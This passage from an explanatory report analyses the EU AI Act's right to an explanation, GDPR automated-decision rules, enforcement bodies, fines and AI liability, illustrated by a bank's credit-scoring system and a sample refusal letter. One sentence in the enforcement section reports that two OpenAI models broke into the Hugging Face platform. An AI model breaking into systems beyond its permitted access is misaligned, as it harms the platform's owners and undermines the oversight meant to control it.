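The row on partly human decisions shows why the legislature needed Article 86. Without it, a bank could add an officer to the process and then argue that the GDPR no longer required it to explain the score, leaving the applicant with less information. Under Article 86, the bank must give an explanation whether or not an officer is involved.

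The GDPR is stronger in other respects. Article 86 entitles a person only to an explanation. If an applicant learns that the bank counted a repaid loan as a debt and wants the decision changed, they would have to use the GDPR's right to have inaccurate data corrected, consumer credit law or the bank's complaints procedure.

### What should the bank write?

The bank does not have to decide which law applies before it answers, because one letter can satisfy all of them. The draft below is for the applicant from earlier sections, who scored 20 points below the cut-off, and assumes that an officer refused the loan in March 2028.

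> We have refused your application for a loan of €8,000. A loan officer made this decision on 14 March 2028 with the help of an AI system that estimates how likely applicants are to repay. The system gave you 430 points, and we normally refuse applicants with fewer than 450. The officer read your payslips and bank statements and found no reason to depart from the score. The system used your monthly income after tax (€2,000), your debts (€9,000) and the number of payments you have missed in the past three years (two). Compared with those of our average applicant, your missed payments lowered your score most, followed by your debts. You would have reached 450 points with €2,000 less debt or €400 more monthly income, and 470 with one missed payment instead of two. These figures assume that your other details stay the same. We sometimes update the system, so we cannot promise that a new application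 will succeed. If any of these details are wrong, or if we should know something else about your situation, you can write to us, and an officer who took no part in this decision will review your application. You can also complain to the data protection authority or the market surveillance authority.

Many applicants will find the list of data most useful, because they can check it. Someone who repaid €2,000 of the recorded debt last year can see that the figure is wrong and that the mistake led to the refusal. A letter saying only that the application "did not meet our lending criteria" would give them no reason to check the figure.

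The statement about the officer has to be true. If the bank's logs show that the officer had the file open for 40 seconds, the letter misdescribes the system's role, which is one of the two things Article 86 requires the bank to explain. The bank would also be giving the applicant evidence that the decision was effectively automated and so fell under Article 22 of the GDPR.

#### Models with more inputs

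This letter is easy to write because the model has only three inputs. With 200 inputs, the bank would have to choose the "main elements" and might be tempted to pick the least embarrassing ones. It should set a rule in advance, such as always naming the four inputs that lowered the score most, and keep the full list in case an authority asks for it.

The promise in the fourth paragraph also becomes riskier with a complicated model, because €2,000 less debt might be enough for approval today but not if the applicant also changes jobs. Günther and colleagues' Explanation Cards state how far an explanation holds, and their loan card is written for the applicant rather than the bank's staff. It ends by stating that similar applicants younger than 26.5, with no current account and little in savings, receive the same refusal and advice. An applicant who reads this can see that the model may treat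 older people differently, and can ask the bank why. A bank unwilling to print that statement should reconsider the model.

#### Rankings

Rankings are harder to explain than scores with a fixed cut-off. If an employer interviews the ten best of 200 candidates, whether a candidate gets an interview depends on the other 199. To say for certain that two more years of experience would have been enough, the employer would have to compare the candidate with others whose data it must protect. It can still give the candidate's score, the lowest score that led to an interview, and the criteria that most affected the outcome. It should also say whether a recruiter read the CV.

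### Has Article 86 started to apply?

On the wording of the Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Article 113. When the European Union amended the Act, it postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The legislature did not mention Article 86 in Article 113, though it was precise enough there to exclude Article 6(5) from the delay and give Articles 102 to 110 their own date.

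Neither the Commission nor the Court of Justice appears to have stated which date applies, and published summaries of the amendment do not settle the matter. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, stresses that the general date is unchanged and that the amendment postpones only individual obligations and certain categories of system. This leaves the question open because Article 86 is not one of the postponed obligations, but the systems it covers are in a postponed category. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the delay as covering "the obligations for high-risk AI systems" in general, which would seem to include the duty to explain.

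The usual argument for the later date is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. On this view, no system would count as high-risk until December 2027. The argument is persuasive but not conclusive. Annex III already lists credit scoring, and the amended Article 111(2) refers to "high-risk AI systems" that are on the market *before* the classification rules apply, so the legislature evidently thought the term could describe them.

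However, Article 111(2) provides a better argument for the later date, because it exempts operators of those older systems from everything except the bans unless the design changes significantly. Operators include deployers, who bear the duty in Article 86. Every scoring system that a bank uses today counts as an older system, so someone refused a loan this week probably cannot rely on Article 86, whichever date formally applies.

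Article 86 gives the affected person a right to obtain an explanation from the deployer. That right means little if the Act does not apply to the deployer, which weakens the argument that an exemption for operators does not affect Article 86 because the article creates a right for the affected person rather than a duty for the operator.

If this reading is correct, the gap will last well beyond 2027. A private employer that still ranks candidates in 2031 with a system from early 2027 would owe them no explanation under Article 86, as long as the system's design had not changed significantly. A rejected candidate cannot easily find out how old the system is. For public authorities, the gap should close on 2 August 2030, when the exemption for their older systems ends.

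#### A pending case from Bulgaria

The Court of Justice may clarify some of this in C-245/25, which EU Law Radar, a website that tracks references to the Court, lists as pending. The case involves a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers before the Sofia District Court, in which an expert used software with elements of AI to prepare a report that the court would base its judgment on. The Sofia court asks whether national judges may request an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but still have effects.

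It also raises the question of whether Article 86 requires the expert to give a full account of the algorithm, including elementary calculations, or only to have checked the result against professional experience. EU Law Radar argues that requiring a full account would make proprietary software almost unusable in court, while accepting a check against experience would let the software licence determine how much anyone can explain. *Dun & Bradstreet* suggests a middle course, in which the expert explains the method and principles without reproducing every calculation.

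The case may not produce an answer. The Annex III entry on justice covers systems meant to assist a judicial authority, and it is not clear that an expert counts as one. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) argued in May that the reference could not succeed under Article 86, at least not yet, and that it also had structural problems.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

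The GDPR rights may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 in an "omnibus" bill separate from the one that became the 2026 amendment of the AI Act. The change does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

Article 22 is currently worded as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, which the Court in *SCHUFA* treated as a prohibition with exceptions. The Commission's version would state when firms may take such decisions. The three permitted situations would stay, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. This would help a bank that wants to refuse loans without involving a loan officer. Under the current text, an applicant can argue that automation was convenient but not necessary, because banks long assessed borrowers by hand.

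The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention, to contest the decision, and to information about the logic involved. But it would also let firms reject access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might try to use this to refuse an explanation to an applicant who wants it for a discrimination claim. Such a refusal would be hard to reconcile with *Dun & Bradstreet*, where the Court tied the explanation to the person's ability to challenge the decision.

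## Who enforces the duties, and who pays when they fail?

National authorities enforce most of the duties on high-risk systems, and the Commission's AI Office enforces the rest. Both can fine a firm or order it to correct or withdraw a system. The fines go to public budgets, so an applicant whom a bank wrongly refused gets none of the money and normally has to sue for compensation under another law.

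### Who supervises whom?

Each member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority for AI. For a bank that scores borrowers, Article 74(6) gives this role to the financial supervisor, because the scoring is directly connected with the bank's financial services. If the same bank uses software to rank job applicants, the authority that supervises other employers is responsible, because the ranking lacks that direct connection. A member state may choose another authority instead of the financial supervisor if it ensures coordination.

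The article is less clear about the vendor, which is not a financial institution. It covers systems "used by" such institutions, so the financial supervisor might be responsible for the whole scoring system. But a financial supervisor normally has no relationship with a software company, and a member state may prefer another authority to check the vendor. The two authorities would then have to share evidence, since the vendor has the test results and the bank has the records of refusals.

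The AI Office has exclusive competence over two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model or by another company in the same corporate group. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The first group has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, systems provided by police forces or border authorities, and systems that financial institutions provide for their financial services.

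The AI Office supervises the deployers of these systems only if they are also the provider or belong to its group.

| Firm and system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Bank that scores borrowers with a vendor's system | Financial supervisor, unless the member state has chosen another authority |
| Police force that uses a high-risk system | Data protection authority or a similarly independent body |
| AI company that sells a recruitment system built on its own general-purpose model | AI Office |
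| Employer that buys this recruitment system | National authority |
| Company that sells a recruitment system built on another company's model | National authority |

In the amendment's recitals, the European Union justified the AI Office's role on grounds of coherence, since the Commission already supervises the underlying models. This makes sense for faults that come from the model, but it also means two authorities may have to investigate one unfair rejection, with the AI Office examining the system's design and a national authority examining how the employer used it.

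A national authority that suspects the AI company of a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, and the system may go on rejecting candidates in the meantime. If a national authority is instead investigating a system built on another company's model and cannot get the information it needs about that model, the AI Office can enforce access and must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

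### Are the authorities ready?

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, only nine of the 27 had fully done so by 17 June 2026. Twelve had partly done so, for instance by drafting a law, and six had designated none. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted eight national contact points on the Commission's list in March, and the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of its eight entries as awaiting a final national decision.

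Germany has since adopted an implementing law, which took effect on 29 July 2026, gives the Bundesnetzagentur a central role and includes rules on fines, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026).

Sources disagree about whether Denmark has a national supervisor. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the nine because a Danish law has named three market surveillance authorities since August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that the country still had none. The article was about the new disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes, so the sources may disagree because the 2025 law does not cover those rules.

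Appointing an authority does not guarantee good supervision. Ireland has divided the work among 15 existing bodies, which know their sectors, but a rejected applicant may struggle to tell which one is responsible. Hungary chose its Minister for Enterprise Development, although the Act requires authorities to act independently and impartially. A minister whose job is to help companies grow may be reluctant to fine them. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a member state that designates no authority.

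The Commission's first enforcement steps concerned general-purpose models. On 1 September 2026, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies for information on safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). It later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Neither step was a finding that anyone had broken the law. The vendor and the bank cannot breach their high-risk duties until those duties begin in December 2027.

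Staffing may be a problem at EU level too. The Commission's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The amended Act promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations. By October, critics were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the dispute.

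An authority also has to learn about a problem before it can act. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to 高 (2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Unlike a break-in, a credit model that scores recent immigrants too low may not make the news, so complaints and routine checks matter more for high-risk systems.

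### What can an authority demand and order?

An authority can obtain the vendor's documentation and data and, as a last resort, its source code. Where appropriate, the vendor must also provide remote access through a software interface. This access may be more useful than the code because it lets an inspector directly test the system for discrimination.

Deployers must also cooperate. The Act extends the EU's general market surveillance regulation to them, so the authority can ask the bank for its logs and evidence of how its officers review files. That regulation also allows unannounced inspections and purchases under a cover identity. An inspector could, for example, subscribe to a recruitment service as an ordinary employer and upload matched CVs. Authorities must protect the trade secrets they see and may request only data they strictly need.

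If an authority has sufficient reason to think that the scoring system presents a risk, Article 79 sets out what happens next:

1. The authority evaluates whether the system meets all the Act's requirements.
2. If it finds a breach, it orders the firm responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days.
3. If the firm does not do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
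4. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If another authority objects or the Commission considers the measure unlawful, the Commission decides within six months.

Fifteen working days is a short time to retrain and retest a credit model, so a vendor with a serious bias problem may have to switch the system off before repairing it. This gives banks another reason to plan for lending without it.

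Under Article 82, if a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to people's rights, the authority must require the vendor or the bank to remove that risk. This partly makes up for the lack of numerical limits in the technical requirements, because a vendor can be required to fix a system even when its paperwork is complete.

The AI Office has further powers over the systems it supervises. It can enter and seal business premises, order a company to explain its system, and make a company's promises legally binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders. For a company with €2 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €274,000 a day.

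### Equality bodies and complaints

Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain information about AI systems. Before the 2026 amendment, they had their own right of access to documents about Annex III systems and had to inform the market surveillance authority of each request. They now send their requests to that authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary and hand it over without undue delay.

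Authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask for any information created or maintained under the Act, and Article 77 no longer limits them to Annex III systems. If documents are not enough to show whether a system discriminates, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. They also keep any powers they have under other laws to question firms directly.

The new procedure saves firms from answering the same question twice, but it makes the rights bodies depend on a market surveillance authority that may not exist. According to the Future of Life Institute, all 27 member states had named their rights bodies by June 2026, but six had not appointed a market surveillance authority, so an equality body in one of those six would have had nobody to send its request to.

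Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think a firm has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Complainants do not have to be affected themselves, so a charity could test a recruitment tool and then complain about it. The Commission has also opened an online complaints tool for systems the AI Office supervises.

The right to complain under Article 85 is weaker than the one under the GDPR. The market surveillance authority must take complaints "into account" in its work, but Article 85 does not require it to decide each case or reply by a certain date. Under the GDPR, someone who hears nothing from the data protection authority for three months can go to court. A refused applicant who suspects an error in their data should therefore complain to both authorities.

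Bank employees can also report breaches, and EU whistleblower law protects them if they do. A loan officer who has only two minutes to review each file, for example, may know more about the quality of oversight than any inspector.

### How large can the fines be?

Article 99 sets maximum fines in three tiers. For most firms, the limit is a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) it is the lower of the two. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, except in fines for banned practices.

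| Breach | Amount and share of turnover | Small mid-caps | SMEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | Higher of the two | Lower of the two |
| Most duties of providers and deployers, including disclosure | €15 million or 3% | Lower of the two | Lower of the two |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | Lower of the two | Lower of the two |

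Suppose a lender with a turnover of €2 billion breaks Article 26 because the officers who oversee its scoring system have no authority to overrule a score. Three per cent of its turnover is €60 million, which is more than €15 million, so the maximum fine is €60 million.

The other lender is a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million. Its maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €3 million, because that is less than €15 million. Before the amendment, the maximum would have been €15 million. If this lender used a banned form of social scoring instead, its maximum would be €35 million, more than a third of its turnover.

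The maximum fine jumps when a firm outgrows the small mid-cap category. A firm with €200 million in turnover could then be fined up to €15 million for breaching Article 26, which is 7.5% of its turnover. For the €2 billion lender, the limit is 3%.

These amounts are maximums, and the authority must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether the firm acted intentionally, what the firm gained, and what it did to reduce the harm. The authority must also consider other fines for the same conduct, such as those under the GDPR.

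The chance of being caught matters as much as the maximum fine. Suppose the large lender saves €2 million a year by employing too few reviewers, and has a 2% chance each year of receiving the maximum fine. Its expected annual fine is 0.02 × €60 million = €1.2 million, so breaking the law would still save it money. A bank must also consider its reputation and its relationship with its supervisor, but a member state that wants fines to deter firms would do well to hire inspectors.

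Member states decide to what extent authorities may fine public bodies. A benefits office might therefore face no fine for a failure that would cost a bank millions. One argument for sparing the office is that taxpayers would pay the fine and the office could have less money for claimants. Ordering the office to stop using the system may be a better sanction.

### Which duties have no EU-wide fine?

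The middle tier applies only to the provisions listed in Article 99(4). In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the list includes Article 16 for providers, Article 26 for deployers and Article 50 on disclosure. It omits Article 27 on fundamental rights impact assessments, Article 86 on explanations and the duty to promote AI literacy.

Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents, are not listed either. This gap is smaller, because Article 16 requires a quality management system with procedures for both. A vendor that has no procedure for reporting incidents can therefore be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. It is less clear that a vendor with a good procedure can be fined under this tier for failing to report a particular incident.

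The legislature reopened the list in 2026 and added Article 25(2) and (4). An authority can now fine a vendor for refusing to help a bank that has become the provider of the vendor's system, or a supplier for not entering into the required written agreement. The legislature did not add Articles 27 and 86, so their absence is unlikely to be just an old drafting mistake.

National law can penalise breaches of Articles 27 and 86, for which the Act sets no fine amount. Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties for "any infringement" of the Act by operators, which, read literally, includes breaches of these two articles. But member states may choose warnings or non-monetary measures instead of fines, so a bank that skips its rights assessment could face a large fine in one country and a reprimand in another.

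An authority can also order the bank to complete the assessment. If an assessment looks false, the authority can ask questions about it, and a misleading answer exposes the bank to a fine from the lowest tier. For the lender with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €20 million. That tier covers only replies to requests, so a misleading statement in the original notification would not trigger the fine.

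Under Article 75c, the AI Office can impose middle-tier fines for a breach of any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) omits. Suppose an AI company hires staff with a recruitment system built on its own general-purpose model, and ignores a rejected candidate's request for an explanation. The AI Office could fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover. If a supermarket bought the same system and ignored the same request, any fine would depend on national law.

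Nothing about the candidates justifies this difference, which arose because the 2026 amendment gave the AI Office its own list of powers. Adding Articles 27 and 86 to Article 99(4) would be the simplest way to remove the difference.

### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the AI Act and help people who sued over harm caused by AI. A court could have ordered a firm to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that the firm's fault caused the system's harmful output. The claimant would still have had to show fault and a loss.

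The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because no agreement was foreseeable. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* finds that no successor has been proposed. The main new EU law on liability for AI is therefore the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), which member states must apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

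### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not at fault. The revised version expressly covers software, including AI systems, unless it is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

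Proving a defect in an AI system is hard for someone who has never seen its documentation. The directive helps in several ways:

- If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets.
- If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
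- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Suppose AI software that prioritises emergency patients gives a low priority to someone having a heart attack, and the delay injures them. The patient could demand the manufacturer's test results and would not have to find the faulty parameter in the model. A breach of the AI Act's accuracy requirements might also help establish a defect.

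The directive's presumptions cannot help the refused loan applicant recover the extra interest charged by another lender, because that is pure economic loss. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally. Its recitals state that pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

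There may be exceptions. If a benefits system wrongly stopped someone's only income, they might develop medically recognised depression. They could try to claim compensation from the system's manufacturer, but would have to show that a defect in the software caused the illness. The benefits office would not normally be liable under the directive because it did not manufacture the software.

### What can a refused applicant sue for?

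Banks are generally free to decide whom they lend to, so a mistaken refusal is not unlawful in itself. The applicant has to find a legal duty that the bank broke.

If the bank relied on wrong data or made an unlawful automated decision, the applicant's most obvious claim is under the GDPR. Article 82 entitles people to compensation for financial and non-material damage caused by a breach. The applicant has to show the breach and the damage, and the bank escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that a breach alone does not entitle someone to compensation, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

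Suppose the bank counted a repaid loan as debt, and the applicant then borrowed €8,000 from another lender at 12% interest instead of the bank's 7%. If they owed the whole amount for a year, the mistake cost them €400. Hiring a lawyer and an expert on credit models could easily cost more.

Discrimination law helps if the refusal was connected with a protected characteristic. EU law bans discrimination based on sex or ethnic origin in access to services such as loans. If the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the bank must prove that it did not discriminate. Those facts are hard to get because an applicant sees only their own refusal. EU law gives less protection against age discrimination in lending than at work, so an applicant who received a lower score for being young may have to rely on national law.

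People may also be able to claim under national law on negligence and other wrongs. In Germany, for example, someone can claim damages for the breach of a law meant to protect individuals. The courts would have to decide whether the AI Act's duties on oversight or data quality count as such a law. Claims against a benefits office usually start with an administrative appeal, which can establish the mistake and restore the payment.

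Consumer organisations may solve the problem of small claims. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the EU directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations sue a business on behalf of many consumers. In the bank's rights assessment described earlier, the model's weakness with short credit files led to 210 extra wrongful refusals a year. If each cost the applicant €400, the total would be €84,000, which could make an expert's report worth paying for.

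A representative action lets an organisation bring claims on consumers' behalf but does not create a new right to damages, so the organisation still needs a law that entitles those consumers to compensation. Because these actions protect only consumers, job applicants and benefit claimants will usually need another procedure.

If the bank pays, it may try to recover the money from the vendor. Its success will depend largely on their contract, which may limit the vendor's liability. The vendor's insurance may not cover the claim. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* refers to exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026. A small vendor without cover could owe far more than it can pay.

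### Should the EU add liability rules for AI?

Supporters of further rules can point to the people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. High-risk uses in lending, recruitment and public benefits mostly threaten people's income and equal treatment, and the directive does not cover these harms when they occur alone. Private claims would also provide some enforcement where the national authority is weak or missing.

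This argument is stronger because failures are hard to prove. If a wrongful refusal costs each applicant €400 but only one in 20 wins a claim, the bank pays an average of €20 per refusal and has little financial reason to prevent the €400 loss. Similarly, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that if a client can prove only half of a provider's failures, the contract must promise twice the loss to compensate the client in full. Disclosure rules and presumptions make more failures provable, so each award can stay closer to the actual loss.

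Opponents reply that the EU has just changed the law and should first see how it works. The GDPR and discrimination law already ease the burden of proof in some cases, and the AI Act's logs and technical files should give courts better evidence after 2027. More rules would add legal costs, which small vendors would find hardest to bear. Banks might also lend more cautiously to people with short credit files, or go back to human decisions that are no fairer and leave fewer records.

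A deeper problem with making lenders pay for every wrongful refusal, regardless of fault, is that every useful credit model refuses some people who would have repaid, and nobody can identify them because they never received the loan. A court can establish that the bank used a wrong debt figure, but it usually cannot establish that an applicant with correct data and a low score would have repaid.

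That is a good argument against strict liability for bad predictions, but not against better access to evidence. A narrower rule could let a court order the bank and the vendor to disclose their records, and presume a breach if they failed to keep the logs the AI Act requires. It would apply to financial loss and discrimination as well as injury. A bank that meets its duties should still be able to defend itself by showing that its data were correct and its officers had properly reviewed the file.
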